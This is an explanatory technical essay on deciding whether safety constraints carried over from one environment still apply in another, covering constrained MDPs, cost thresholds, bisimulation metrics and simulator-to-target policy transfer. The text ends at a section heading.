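# Deciding when inherited safety constraints still apply in a changed environment

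## Inherited constraints, changed environments and the two errors

An inherited constraint is a safety rule that a system picks up in one environment (the source environment) and carries into another (the target environment). For example, a delivery robot may operate on a public pavement with a speed limit that its engineers chose for a warehouse. A language model that learned in chat to refuse certain requests may later run as an agent with access to files and a terminal. No two environments are alike, so a person or a program has to judge whether the differences matter for the rule.

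Constraints take several forms, which affect how easy they are to check or change. The simplest is an explicit rule, such as a speed limit in the control software. A standing instruction, such as "ask before deleting anything", is similar, but it is part of the text a language-model agent works from and has an effect only while that text is still there.

A learned cost is an estimate of danger that a system derives from experience. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) let simulated robots practise in a setting where failures did no lasting damage, while a neural network called the safety critic learned to estimate the probability that an action would end in a fall or a dropped object. On a new task, the robot then avoided any action whose estimated risk was above a threshold. In navigation, four-legged walking and object handling, this led to substantially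 fewer accidents than standard training. But the critic learned its estimates from outcomes in the practice setting, so their accuracy depends on how closely the new setting matches it.

A safety constraint is hardest to inspect when it is a trained habit, because there is no separate rule or critic to look at. Training has shaped the policy, which determines the action the system takes in each state, so that it tends to avoid unsafe actions. Further training can gradually remove this habit without anyone deciding to remove it. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. One of their tests used a simulated running robot that had to stay below about 3.2 m/s while it lost and regained a leg every million time steps. Existing methods generally failed to respect the safety limits and remember earlier conditions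 at the same time.

### The constrained Markov decision process

Research on safe reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from reward under safety limits, mostly writes constraints in one format. This is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It consists of

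- a set of states S and a set of actions A;
- the dynamics P(s′ | s, a), the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s;
- a reward r(s, a) and a cost c(s, a), where the cost scores unsafe events;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later events count for less;
- a cost budget d.

The problem is to find the policy π that does the following, with both sums running over the time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

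maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

The system should earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected discounted cost at or below d. A policy that meets this limit counts as safe, however little reward it earns.

A new environment can differ from the old one in P, c or d, so Coursey and colleagues give each environment its own version of all three. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) match every state of the target to a state of the source. They prove that any policy that is safe in the source is also safe in the target if this matching preserves the expected cost of every action under every policy and the source budget is no larger than the target budget. The result is hard to apply because it is usually unknown whether the matching preserves expected costs.

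Even the same budget can be stricter or looser in a new environment. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) points out that many tasks set the limit as an undiscounted sum over an episode, and that the limit has to be on the same scale as the cost it bounds. Suppose each unsafe step costs 1 and the budget is 10 per episode. The system may then be unsafe for a tenth of a 100-step episode, but for only a hundredth of a 1,000-step episode.

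### A speed limit on three surfaces

For example, a vehicle might need to be able to stop within 5 m. Under steady full braking, its stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Setting this distance to 5 m gives a speed limit of √(2μg × 5). On a road with μ = 0.7, the limit is 8.3 m/s, about 30 km/h. The engineers write 8.3 into the software, and the road later changes.

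| Target road | Friction μ | Highest speed that allows a stop in 5 m | Stopping distance at the old limit | Old limit of 8.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same road, repainted | 0.7 | 8.3 m/s | 5.0 m | Still fits |
| Snow | 0.2 | 4.4 m/s | 17.5 m | Too weak |
| Grippier dry road | 0.9 | 9.4 m/s | 3.9 m | Needlessly strict |

These friction coefficients are ordinary. *Real-time Object and Event Detection Service through Computer Vision and Edge Computing* (2025) lists 0.7 to 0.8 for dry asphalt or concrete and 0.2 to 0.3 for packed snow, while *muSync-GS* (2026), on synthetic driving video, cites 0.8 to 1.0 for bare dry roads. The formula also leaves out reaction time. Half a second of delay would lower the limit on the original road from 8.3 to about 5.5 m/s, so a change of driver or onboard computer can matter as much as a change of weather.

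Repainting changes what every camera sees, but it doesn't affect braking as long as the paint doesn't change the grip. Snow changes the dynamics P, while the cost (say, 1 whenever the vehicle fails to stop in time) and the budget stay the same. The speed limit is not part of the CMDP. Someone calculated it from one set of dynamics, and it is valid for those dynamics.

On both the snowy road and the grippy road, the vehicle has a misfitting constraint, which is one it keeps although it no longer fits. The constraint is too weak to protect on the snowy road and needlessly strict on the grippy one. The other error is a wrongly dropped constraint, which the system abandons although the hazard is still present. For example, a vehicle might treat the repainted road as a new place and discard its speed limit.

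Fixed limits lead to the first error because they are too strict in some conditions and too loose in others. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *VLM-CASE* that settings cautious enough for ice severely limit a car's performance on dry asphalt, while settings for asphalt are unsafe on ice. Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of needless strictness in *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction*. In their simulations, where friction could lie anywhere from 0.2 to 1.05, a controller that kept updating its friction estimate needed 24.4% less time than a conservative baseline.

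Robots that train in simulation face the same trade-off. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a policy can stay within its safety limit on average across many simulated environments and still exceed it in the real one, because the simulators underestimate how unsafe the policy is there. *SPiDR* adds a penalty wherever the simulators disagree, which makes the policy safer but can also rule out behaviour that is safe but uncertain.

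### Number, purpose and hazard

Whether a rule still applies depends on its number, its purpose and the hazard it addresses, meaning the way harm comes about. In the example, the number is 8.3 m/s, the purpose is to be able to stop within 5 m, and the hazard is that someone steps into the vehicle's path and is hit. Any one of these can still hold after a change that invalidates the other two.

On snow, the speed limit no longer ensures that the vehicle stops within 5 m, but the purpose and the hazard remain. In fog, if the sensors now detect a pedestrian only 3 m ahead, stopping within 5 m is no longer enough, so the stated purpose is inadequate too, though the hazard remains. At μ = 0.7, the limit would have to fall to 6.4 m/s to stop the vehicle within 3 m. If a fence keeps people off the track and there is nothing else to hit, the hazard is gone, even though the friction, sensors and speed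 limit are unchanged.

Legal theory has long dealt with this problem. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as a generalisation with a justification behind it, and says that in particular cases following the rule will not serve that justification. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. A restaurant's "no dogs" rule needlessly excludes a well-behaved guide dog and does not exclude bears. In Schauer's terms, a needlessly strict constraint is over-inclusive and one that is too weak is under-inclusive.

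Schauer's account gives a reason to hesitate before letting a system ignore a constraint's wording and serve its purpose. Rules also allocate power. A police officer who may only enforce a 55 mph limit has much less discretion than one told to "ensure safe driving". A system that may reinterpret every constraint by its purpose has the second officer's discretion, and whoever set the constraints has lost some control. However, *Law Informs Code* (2022) argues that a standard such as "drive reasonably" can generalise better than a fixed number to situations that nobody foresaw. Both points seem right, and how much each weighs depends on how far one trusts the system's judgement.

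Language models can distinguish a rule's wording from its purpose. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, gave people and models stories in which someone broke a rule's text, its purpose, both or neither. For instance, a blind man brings a guide dog into a restaurant, or a customer brings an unruly monkey. Both text and purpose affected whether the 13 models judged that the rule had been broken, much as they did for people. This held for stories written after the training cutoff of the models tested on them, so memory of published examples does not explain it. However, judging a short story that states the rule's purpose is easier than noticing in the middle of a task that a purpose has lapsed.

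### When to keep a constraint

Suppose for now that the only options are to keep the constraint or to drop it. Let p be the probability that the hazard is present in the target environment. Wrongly dropping the constraint costs L, and wrongly keeping it costs C. Dropping then has an expected cost of pL, and keeping has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Keeping is the better choice when pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

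p > C/(C + L)

With L = 100 and C = 1, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%, so the system should keep the constraint unless it is about 99% sure that the hazard is gone.

This is a standard result. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general version for machine learning and shows that it can be best to act as if the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Medicine uses the same threshold, written as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. The threshold can also be high. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), on the allocation of donor kidneys, one kind of error is half as bad as the other, so the threshold is two thirds.

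The threshold is only as accurate as the costs used to calculate it, and Elkan warns that people often measure costs from different baselines without noticing. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) gives a threshold of C/L instead of C/(C + L) because it counts the cost of protection, C, whether or not ice forms. The extra loss from going unprotected on an icy night is therefore L − C, and substituting that for L in C/(C + L) gives C/L. The two thresholds are nearly equal when L is 100 times C, but when L is only twice C, C/(C + L) is a third and C/L is a half.

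Another error is double counting. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) shows that the formula does not hold if the probability and the losses are not independent, for example when doctors define a disease by the event that the treatment should prevent. For the vehicle, p should be the chance that people can get onto the road, and L the expected harm if they can. Someone who takes p to be the chance of a collision and also reduces L because collisions are rare has counted the rarity twice and will drop the limit too readily.

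The rule also leaves out irreversible harm. It compares averages, which suit losses that can be absorbed and made up later. If an operator drops a constraint in 100 separate environments, each with a 0.9% chance that the hazard is present, every decision is correct by the 1% threshold, yet the chance of wrongly dropping the constraint at least once is about 60%. A good average is little comfort if one such error can destroy the system or kill someone. The CMDP has the same weakness, since its budget limits expected cost and tolerates occasional violations. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast this with limits that must hold at every step, such as the maximum torque on a robot's joints, where one excess can permanently damage the hardware. Timing matters too, because an operator who keeps a constraint today can still drop it tomorrow, but restoring it after an accident does not undo the harm.

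Another option is to modify the constraint. On the snowy road the hazard is certainly present, so under the rule the limit of 8.3 m/s stays, and the vehicle then needs 17.5 m to stop. Neither keeping nor dropping the limit works here, because the vehicle needs a limit of 4.4 m/s. In the VLM-CASE system, a vision-language model labels the surface in the camera image as dry, wet or snowy, and the software recalculates the safety limits from that label. The controller completed every simulated trial and outperformed a conventional one. That is encouraging, but the labels came from the conditions available in the simulator, so the system was never tested on a surface outside its list. The controller built by Zhou and colleagues partly guards against this kind of problem. When the tyres begin to slide and the readings stop fitting the model, it stops learning and shifts its estimate towards low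 grip.

Finally, the rule assumes that no more evidence can be gathered. Djulbegovic and colleagues state this assumption for the medical version, which applies when no further test is available. Often a further test is available, and *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) works through the equivalent problem for engineers who can inspect a structure before deciding whether to repair it. If L = 100, C = 1 and p = 1%, keeping the constraint has an expected loss of 0.99 and dropping it has an expected loss of 1.00. Acting on a test that catches 90% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 10% of safe environments reduces the expected loss to about 0.20, half from missed hazards and half from false alarms. The test is worth running if the losses from running it, including any delay, are less than about 0.79. A test is most valuable when p is close to the threshold,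 where the choice is hardest, and has very little value when p is near 0 or 1.

### Three notions of similarity

The hard part of applying the formula is estimating p. Three notions of similarity could provide evidence about p and about whether a number still serves its purpose.

A bisimulation metric is a distance between states that is small when the same actions lead to similar results, both immediately and later. By this measure, the repainted road is the same as the old one, and the snowy road is far from it because braking there has a different result.

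Distribution-shift detection checks whether the data a system now receives differs from the data its makers built it on by more than chance would explain. A detector that works on camera images would probably react to the new paint, which is harmless, and might miss black ice, which is hard to see.

Causal invariance means that a relation between causes and an outcome stays the same when other parts of the environment change. Speed and friction determine braking distance in the same way on all three roads, so a limit that the vehicle recalculates from friction can be used on all of them, unlike the fixed number 8.3.

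## Bisimulation metrics in policy transfer between small simulated worlds

Bisimulation defines exactly how the repainted road is the same as the old one. It comes from concurrency theory, the part of computer science that studies processes running side by side. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, credits Givan, Dean and Greig with adapting it in 2003 to Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are CMDPs without the cost and the budget.

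To apply the definition, sort all the states of an MDP into groups. The grouping is a bisimulation if any two states in the same group meet two conditions:

- each action earns the same immediate reward in both states;
- each action has the same probability of leading to any given group from both states.

Two states are bisimilar if some grouping of this kind puts them together. Bisimilar states have the same optimal value, which is the expected discounted reward that the best policy earns starting from each state. Because the second condition is about groups rather than individual states, the grouping can ignore details that don't affect later rewards. Castro's example is a grid maze with an exact copy stacked on top, where the agent has a 50% chance of jumping to the other level at every move. Each cell is bisimilar to its copy, so a planner can treat the two as one and halve the number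 of states.

Exact bisimulation is too strict for most comparisons between environments. Two states with crash risks of 1% and 1.001% per step are not bisimilar, just as two states with risks of 1% and 50% are not. Probabilities estimated from data almost never match exactly, so almost every new environment would count as different.

### From an exact match to a distance

Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, which they first presented in 2004, replaced the yes-or-no test with a number. Their bisimulation metric d is zero when two states are bisimilar and grows as their rewards and prospects diverge. In the form that later work mostly uses, the distance between states s and t is

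d(s, t) = maxₐ { |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ W(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a); d) }

For each action, the formula adds the difference in immediate reward to γ times the difference between the resulting states. The distance is the largest of these totals.

W is the Wasserstein distance, also known as the Kantorovich distance. If each distribution over next states is a kilogram of sand divided into piles, one per state, then W is the least work needed to turn one arrangement into the other. Moving an amount m from state x to state y takes m × d(x, y) units of work. Moving probability between two nearly equivalent states therefore takes almost no work, while moving it from a safe state to a disastrous one takes a lot.

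The formula defines the distances using W, which itself depends on those distances. They can be computed by starting with every distance at zero and applying the formula repeatedly. Each round accounts for one more step into the future, and the distances converge.

Ferns and colleagues compared states within one environment, but an inherited constraint moves between two. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, work with a version that takes s from a source environment and s′ from a target environment, each with its own rewards and dynamics:

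d(s, s′) = maxₐ { |r₁(s, a) − r₂(s′, a)| + γ W(P₁(· | s, a), P₂(· | s′, a); d) }

Other researchers had already used this formula. Tao and his co-authors proved that it has the properties of a distance. It is symmetric, it gives zero when a state is compared with itself in an identical environment, and going through a third environment never shortens the total distance.

To study safety, we can replace the reward r with the cost c. The mathematics is the same, except that the optimal value is now the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve.

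### Crash risks of 1% and 5%

A simple example world has two states, driving and crashed, and one action, carry on. Driving has a cost of 0 per step. A crashed vehicle stays crashed, with a cost of 1 per step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the total discounted cost from the crashed state is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

If the risk of crashing is q per step, the expected cost x from the driving state satisfies x = 0.9 × [10q + (1 − q)x], which gives

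x = 9q/(0.1 + 0.9q)

The risk rises from 1% in the source environment to 5% in the target environment, and the expected cost rises from 0.83 to 3.10. The expected cost is therefore within a budget of 2 in the source but exceeds it in the target.

The metric gives the same result through a different calculation. The two crashed states are at distance 0 because they behave identically. The source's driving state is 9.17 away from the target's crashed state. To turn the source's next-state probabilities (99% driving, 1% crashed) into the target's (95% and 5%), the optimal plan moves four percentage points from driving to crashed and leaves the rest in place.

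| From (source) | To (target) | Probability moved | Distance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Driving | 0.95 | 2.28 | 2.16 |
| Driving | Crashed | 0.04 | 9.17 | 0.37 |
| Crashed | Crashed | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 2.53, and multiplying by γ gives 2.28, the distance between the two driving states. Before rounding, this distance exactly equals the gap between the two expected costs. Iterating from zero gives 0, 0.036 and 0.099 in the first three rounds, and the values then climb towards 2.28. By the error bound that Tao and his co-authors prove, 66 rounds are enough to come within 0.01 of the distance.

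Repainting the source world changes no cost and no crash probability, so the distance is 0.

The distance can serve as a safety certificate. In this example, the expected cost in the target is at most the expected cost in the source plus the distance. The expected cost in the source is 0.83 and the budget is 2, which leaves a margin of 1.17, so any target within 1.17 of the source is guaranteed to stay within budget. The certificate therefore holds for crash risks up to about 2.8%. At 5%, the distance is well over the margin, and the certificate correctly fails.

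A certificate can fail even when the new world is safer. The metric is symmetric, so a move from a 5% world to a 1% world has the same distance, 2.28, as the reverse move. An inherited speed limit may be needlessly strict after the first move and too weak after the second. An operator who finds a large distance therefore still has to work out whether the new world is more or less dangerous.

Small changes can also accumulate. If an operator updates the environment ten times and each update moves it by 0.2, every version is well within the 1.17 margin of the previous one, but the last may be as much as 2.0 from the original. The operator therefore has to compare each new version with the environment in which the constraint was established as safe.

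### What the bounds cover

The certificate was simple because the example has only one action and so only one policy. With more actions, it matters a great deal which policy a bound applies to.

The basic result is that |V₁*(s) − V₂*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′), where V* is the optimal value in each environment and d is the bisimulation distance. With costs in place of rewards, the lowest achievable costs in the two environments differ by no more than this distance. An inherited policy is rarely the one with the lowest cost. A delivery robot would have the fewest accidents if it never left the warehouse, but its real policy accepts some risk in order to make deliveries. The bound can fail for arbitrary policies. *MICo* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2021) gives a small counterexample in which a policy takes different actions in two states, and the gap between its values there can be far larger than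 the distance between the states.

Tao and his co-authors also prove a bound for any transferred policy. A mapping f pairs each target state with a source state, and the system does in the target what its policy would have done in the paired source state. The regret of a policy is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible policy, and the bound, taking the largest value over all states for each term, is

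regret in target ≤ [2/(1 − γ)] × distance + [(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)] × regret in source

This goes beyond the earlier theorem in *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs* (Castro and Precup, 2010), which covers only the source's optimal policy. But the multipliers are large, at 20 and 19 when γ = 0.9. In the crash example, the upper bound on regret is 45.6, but the total cost can never exceed 10, so the bound rules nothing out.

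Regret is also the wrong quantity for a safety budget. The vehicle in the 5% world has zero regret because it has only one action, but its expected cost is 3.10 against a budget of 2. The opposite problem arises if the vehicle can also park at no cost. The driving policy then has a regret of 0.83 in the source, measured in cost, and the bound allows a regret of up to 15.7 in the target, even when the target is an exact copy of the source. An operator needs a limit on how much the cost of one particular policy can change between the two environments.

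### Transfer experiments

Castro and Precup tested whether bisimulation distances could guide transfer in practice. They computed a policy in a small MDP and used the distances to decide which of its actions to carry over to a larger one. Santara and Mitra (2019), in *ExTra*, set out the procedure:

1. Measure the distance from each source state, with its best action, to each action in each target state.
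2. For every target state, take the optimal value of each source state and subtract its distance. The result is a guaranteed minimum value for the transferred action. Pick the source state for which this is highest.
3. In the target state, take the action closest to the best action of the chosen source state.

The chosen source state need not be the most similar one. A source state worth 10 at a distance of 4 guarantees 6, so it is a better choice than a state worth 5 at a distance of 1, which guarantees only 4.

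The standard metric was a poor guide because it measures the worst disagreement over all actions, including ones no sensible policy would take. Castro and Precup got better transfers from variants that reduce this pessimism. One optimistic variant counts a target state as close if at least one action there resembles the best action of the source state. Their transfers also improved when they included temporally extended actions (short routines of several steps) along with single steps.

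These results are about reward and don't carry over easily to constraints. An agent seeking reward needs only one good action in each state, so optimism makes sense. But a safety rule is mostly about bad actions, and the procedure doesn't transfer what the source policy had learned about avoiding them, because it transfers only the source's best actions.

Santara and Mitra used the same distances more modestly, to suggest promising actions to an agent that was still learning a new gridworld. The agent learned faster than it did with four standard exploration methods, and the benefit shrank gradually as the source task became less similar. This is a sensible use of an imperfect guide when a wrong suggestion only wastes time, but the gradual decline is less reassuring when a wrong suggestion can injure someone.

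In the 2025 experiments, Tao and his co-authors tested their bound on randomly generated MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to half of the states. They ran 100 trials at each of nine discount factors from 0.1 to 0.9, and the regret of the transferred policy never exceeded the bound. A similarity measure that other researchers had proposed on empirical grounds in 2016 did fall below the true regret, so it does not guarantee an upper limit on regret.

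In a longer follow-up, *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, Tao, Xu and You (2025) repeated the test with a tighter version of the metric at discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, again with 100 trials each. Twice the largest distance, without the division by 1 − γ, was also above the regret in every trial. At γ = 0.9 that limit is a tenth of the proven one, but they have no proof that it always holds. Random MDPs are also a weak test for safety, because their transitions are spread fairly evenly and they seldom contain anything like a cliff edge.

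The follow-up also includes a physical test on a wireless network that served a camera, a gaming laptop and a smartphone. The researchers built hundreds of candidate simulators from records of the network's operation, measured each one's distance from the real network, trained an agent in each and then ran the agents on the real equipment. The loss of data throughput grew roughly linearly with the distance. A simpler measure that compares only next-step probabilities predicted the loss less well. This is good evidence that the metric can rank environments before anyone deploys a policy. But throughput is an average over frequent events, so the result may not hold for accidents, which are rare.

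### Pessimism, reward and rare disasters

Castro gives an extreme case of the pessimism that Castro and Precup encountered. Two states have the same optimal value, 10K at γ = 0.9, where K is the size of the reward, but the best action is a in one state and b in the other. Because the metric compares a with a and b with b, the distance between the states is also 10K, which has no upper limit because K can be arbitrarily large.

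Castro accepts that a worst-case comparison is desirable for guaranteeing safe behaviour, and this seems right up to a point. When wrongly dropping a constraint is much worse than keeping one unnecessarily, an operator can accept many false alarms. But if a metric raises the alarm in nearly every new environment, the operator learns almost nothing from it and will probably start to ignore it.

Using reward in the metric can make a change in reward look larger than an increase in danger. Suppose the target has the same 1% crash risk as the source but gives 1 more unit of reward for each step of driving. A metric that uses reward puts the driving states 9.17 apart, four times the distance that the fivefold increase in crash risk produced when the metric used cost. Combining reward and cost into one score is worse, because they can cancel out. If every step in the target gives 1 more unit of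 reward and does 1 more unit of harm, the combined score is unchanged and the distance is 0. Computing one distance from cost alone and, if reward matters too, a second from reward avoids both problems. The weights in Santara and Mitra's version do not solve them, because they balance immediate differences against later ones, not reward against harm.

Even a distance based on cost alone can fail to separate rare disasters from minor wear. If the crash risk rises from zero to 1 in 100,000 per step, the distance is about 0.0009, the same as if every step caused an extra 0.00009 of wear. A fleet that drives a million steps a day would have around ten crashes a day in the first case and slightly faster wear in the second. If the designer records only the average cost of a step, the difference can disappear. A step that always costs 0.001 has the same average cost as a step that costs 1,000 once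 in a million times, so two worlds that differ only in this respect are at distance 0.

Discounting has a similar effect on disasters that take time to arrive. At γ = 0.9, a crash 50 steps from now gets only 0.5% of the weight of an immediate one. Raising γ gives later harm more weight but also loosens the bounds, because the multiplier 2/(1 − γ) rises from 20 at γ = 0.9 to 200 at γ = 0.99. Tao and his co-authors list this as the main limitation of their theory, whose bounds become infinite as γ approaches 1. For a hazard that must never occur, it is better to test whether the probability of the event stays below a limit than to test a distance between discounted averages.

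### Unknown dynamics and heavy computation

All the examples so far assume a known crash risk in the target world. Usually nobody knows that risk, and finding it may be the whole difficulty.

Tao and his co-authors give a formula for the number of observations that guarantees a given accuracy. For the two-state crash world, an error below 0.5 with 95% confidence requires about 240,000 observed steps for each state and action. With 20 states, the figure is about 24 million. These are worst-case numbers, and in such a simple world, counting crashes would require far fewer observations. After 10,000 driving steps at a 5% crash risk, the estimate of expected cost would typically be off by only about 0.09. But even this method would require letting about 500 crashes happen.

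The follow-up paper has an algorithm for targets that are known only from recorded data. It works in three stages:

1. Keep the target states for which there are enough observations, and estimate their costs and dynamics from the recorded steps that stay among them.
2. Starting from the same states in the source, add every state that they can lead to.
3. Apply the distance formula repeatedly until the numbers settle.

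The first stage suits a wireless network, where the common states determine performance, but it can omit harmful states, which is a serious flaw for safety. Suppose the operator stops recording whenever a vehicle crashes. The algorithm then has no observations of what follows a crash, so it leaves out the crashed state and every step that led to it. The 5% world now appears to have no crashes, and its distance from the source comes out at 0.83 instead of 2.28. This is below the margin of 1.17, so the more dangerous world is wrongly treated as safe. Anyone who uses the algorithm for a constraint would have to add the harmful states by hand.

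Computation is the other practical barrier. Ferns, Castro and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes*, identified the Wasserstein distance as the computationally demanding part, because it requires solving a small transport problem for every pair of states and every action. According to Castro, Kastner and their co-authors, the work grows in practice with the fifth power of the number of states, so each action takes 3.2 million units of work for 20 states and 10¹⁵ for 1,000 states. If the states are camera images, there are far more than 1,000 possible states.

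There are several ways to reduce the computation. Castro shows that when every action has one certain outcome, the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the two outcomes. He uses this to train neural networks that estimate distances in large or continuous environments. These estimates can be too low, which is the dangerous kind of error for a safety certificate. A designer can also merge states first, for instance with an abstraction that preserves expected costs, or describe each state only by the variables that cause the harm.

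A rough check is sometimes enough. When the two environments have the same states and actions, Tao and his co-authors bound the distance using only the share of probability that has to move, not where it goes. In the crash example, that share is 0.04 and the bound is 3.6, compared with a true distance of 2.28. The calculation fits on one line, and the loss from using it is small. With the budget of 2, the rough check would allow crash risks up to about 2.3%, while the exact metric allows 2.8%.

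### Lax and on-policy variants

The lax bisimulation metric drops the requirement that actions match by name. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden compare each action with the most similar action available in the other state in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, and prove that the resulting bound on optimal values is tighter than the original. In Castro's extreme case the lax distance is 0, because action a in one state does the same as action b in the other. The 2025 follow-up builds this matching into the two-environment metric, which can then compare machines with different sets of controls.

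Matching actions by effect can hide a problem with rules that name an action. Suppose that on one crane, command A slows the hoist and command B releases the load, and that the commands are swapped on another crane. The lax distance between the cranes is 0, but an inherited rule that says "never send command B while people are below" would now forbid slowing the hoist and allow dropping the load. The rule has to be translated in the same way as the actions. The ordinary metric compares B with B, so it would give a large distance here, which would alert the operator. The lax metric therefore suits rules about effects, such as "never release the load", and the ordinary one suits rules tied to particular commands.

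The on-policy metric deals with pessimism differently. Castro replaces the maximum over actions with an average over the actions that a given policy π actually takes:

dπ(s, t) = |rπ(s) − rπ(t)| + γ W(Pπ(· | s), Pπ(· | t); dπ)

Here rπ and Pπ are the policy's average reward and its overall next-state probabilities. The policy's values in the two states differ by at most this distance, and Tao and his co-authors extend the result to two environments. With costs in place of rewards, the inherited policy's expected cost in the target is at most its cost in the source plus the on-policy distance, which is the kind of limit needed to check a budget. This limit has no multiplier of 20 and doesn't require the policy to be optimal.

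Castro, Kastner and their co-authors propose MICo, an on-policy distance that takes less computation. It draws one next state from each distribution independently and averages the distances between them, rather than searching for the way to move probability that covers the least total distance. This lowers the growth in work from the fifth power of the number of states to the fourth, and a program can learn the distance from sampled experience. MICo was designed to help game-playing and control agents learn useful representations, and it improved the agents' scores on two large benchmark suites.

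MICo is less suitable as a safety certificate because it can give a positive distance between identical states. Two driving states that both have a 1% crash risk are 1.39 apart, since MICo draws an outcome from each state independently and one may be a crash when the other is not. That distance exceeds the 1.17 margin in the crash example, so an operator who relied on MICo could not certify even the repainted world, where nothing that matters has changed.

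The exact on-policy metric doesn't have this defect, but it ignores forbidden actions when the policy obeys the rule, which is a more serious problem for inherited constraints. Castro introduced the metric so that actions the policy never takes would not affect the comparison.

For example, the vehicle could have a second action, a shortcut over a frozen lake. The road has a 1% crash risk in both the source and the target. In the source, the shortcut has a 50% crash risk, so a rule forbids it and the policy always takes the road. In one possible target, the ice is just as thin. In another, a bridge makes the shortcut as safe as the road. The on-policy distance from the source is 0 in both cases. This distance correctly indicates whether the policy will stay within its budget if it keeps obeying the rule, but it doesn't help in deciding whether the rule is still necessary. Anyone who dropped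 the rule because the distance was 0 would send vehicles onto thin ice in the first target.

The ordinary metric, which takes a maximum over actions, does separate the two targets, giving 0 for the one with thin ice and 7.36 for the one with the bridge. It would also give 7.36 if the source had the bridge and the target had the thin ice, so the operator would still have to check the shortcut's expected cost to see whether the hazard had gone or had just appeared. Computing that cost requires knowing what happens on the shortcut in the target. The inherited policy will never supply this information, because the rule keeps it off the lake, so the operator has to get it elsewhere, such as from a simulator, another operator's records or a test with an empty vehicle.

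## Safe policies moved from a training simulator to a changed one

A simulator is the usual way to find out what happens on a forbidden route such as the frozen lake, because a simulated crash hurts nobody. An agent can learn to avoid pits by falling into them in the simulator, then keep avoiding them in the real world. Yang and colleagues use two policies. A "safe guide" learns in the simulator from a safety signal alone, with no task to complete. A "student" then learns the real task in the target environment, where violations can do real harm, and the guide protects it while it is inexperienced. The guide's learned behaviour is the inherited constraint, so the method depends on that behaviour still being safe in the target environment.

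### Merging states by expected cost

The student has a sensor for its goal, but the guide has no goal and no such sensor. Yang and colleagues therefore map each target state to one the guide can take as input, by removing the goal reading and keeping the rest. Target states that differ only in the goal's location become the same state under this mapping.

A mapping like this is a cost-preserving abstraction (the technical name is Qᶜ-irrelevance) if it merges two states s and s′ only when

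Qπ(s, a) = Qπ(s′, a) for every policy π and every action a

where Qπ(s, a) is the expected discounted cost of taking action a in state s and following π afterwards.

Suppose a robot is 2 m from a pit and has to fetch a parcel that may be on its left or right. A guide that can't detect the parcel faces the same danger either way, so a metric that compares only costs merges the two states. A bisimulation metric that uses reward would separate them, because a step to the left earns reward in only one. The main gain from comparing costs alone is that a change of task no longer looks like a change of environment, so one guide can serve many tasks in the same place.

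Although the condition is stated for "every policy", the proof uses only policies that ignore whatever the mapping deletes, and the condition can hold for those. It can fail for others. For example, a policy that drives straight at the parcel falls into the pit when the pit is in the way and stays safe when it isn't, so its expected cost depends on where the parcel is. The policies used in the proof can still take any action, including forbidden ones, so the condition covers the shortcut over the lake, which the on-policy distance leaves out.

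### A theorem about a copy of the target

The theorem by Yang and colleagues, that a policy that is safe in the source is also safe in the target, relies on a mapping of this kind and on both environments having the same actions. The proof has three steps:

1. Build the source from the target. For each source state, collect all the target states that map to it and take a weighted average of their costs and dynamics.
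2. Imagine a policy that takes T steps in the source and then continues in the target. With T = 0, its expected cost is simply its cost in the target. Adding a step in the source means averaging over merged states, which all have the same expected cost, so the total doesn't change. By induction, the policy has the same expected cost in both environments.
3. That cost is within the source budget, which is no larger than the target budget, so the policy is safe in the target.

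The most important step is the first, which Yang and colleagues describe in an appendix. It makes the source a compressed copy of the target. In real projects the order is reversed, because engineers build the simulator first, from what they believe about a target they may not have seen.

In the two-state crash world, suppose the simulator has a crash risk of 1% per step, the target has 5%, and the mapping deletes only the goal. The mapping is still cost-preserving, because moving the goal doesn't affect the crash risk. But the source in the theorem is built by averaging the target, so its crash risk would be 5%, not this simulator's 1%. As in the earlier example, the guide stays within a budget of 2 in the simulator but exceeds it in the target.

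So the theorem assumes the similarity that an operator wants to establish. Anyone who could check its first step would already know the target's dangers well enough to calculate the guide's expected cost directly. The theorem is still useful because it shows that a new goal is harmless if the physics and the hazards are the same, which leaves the operator to find out whether they are.

### The guide and the student

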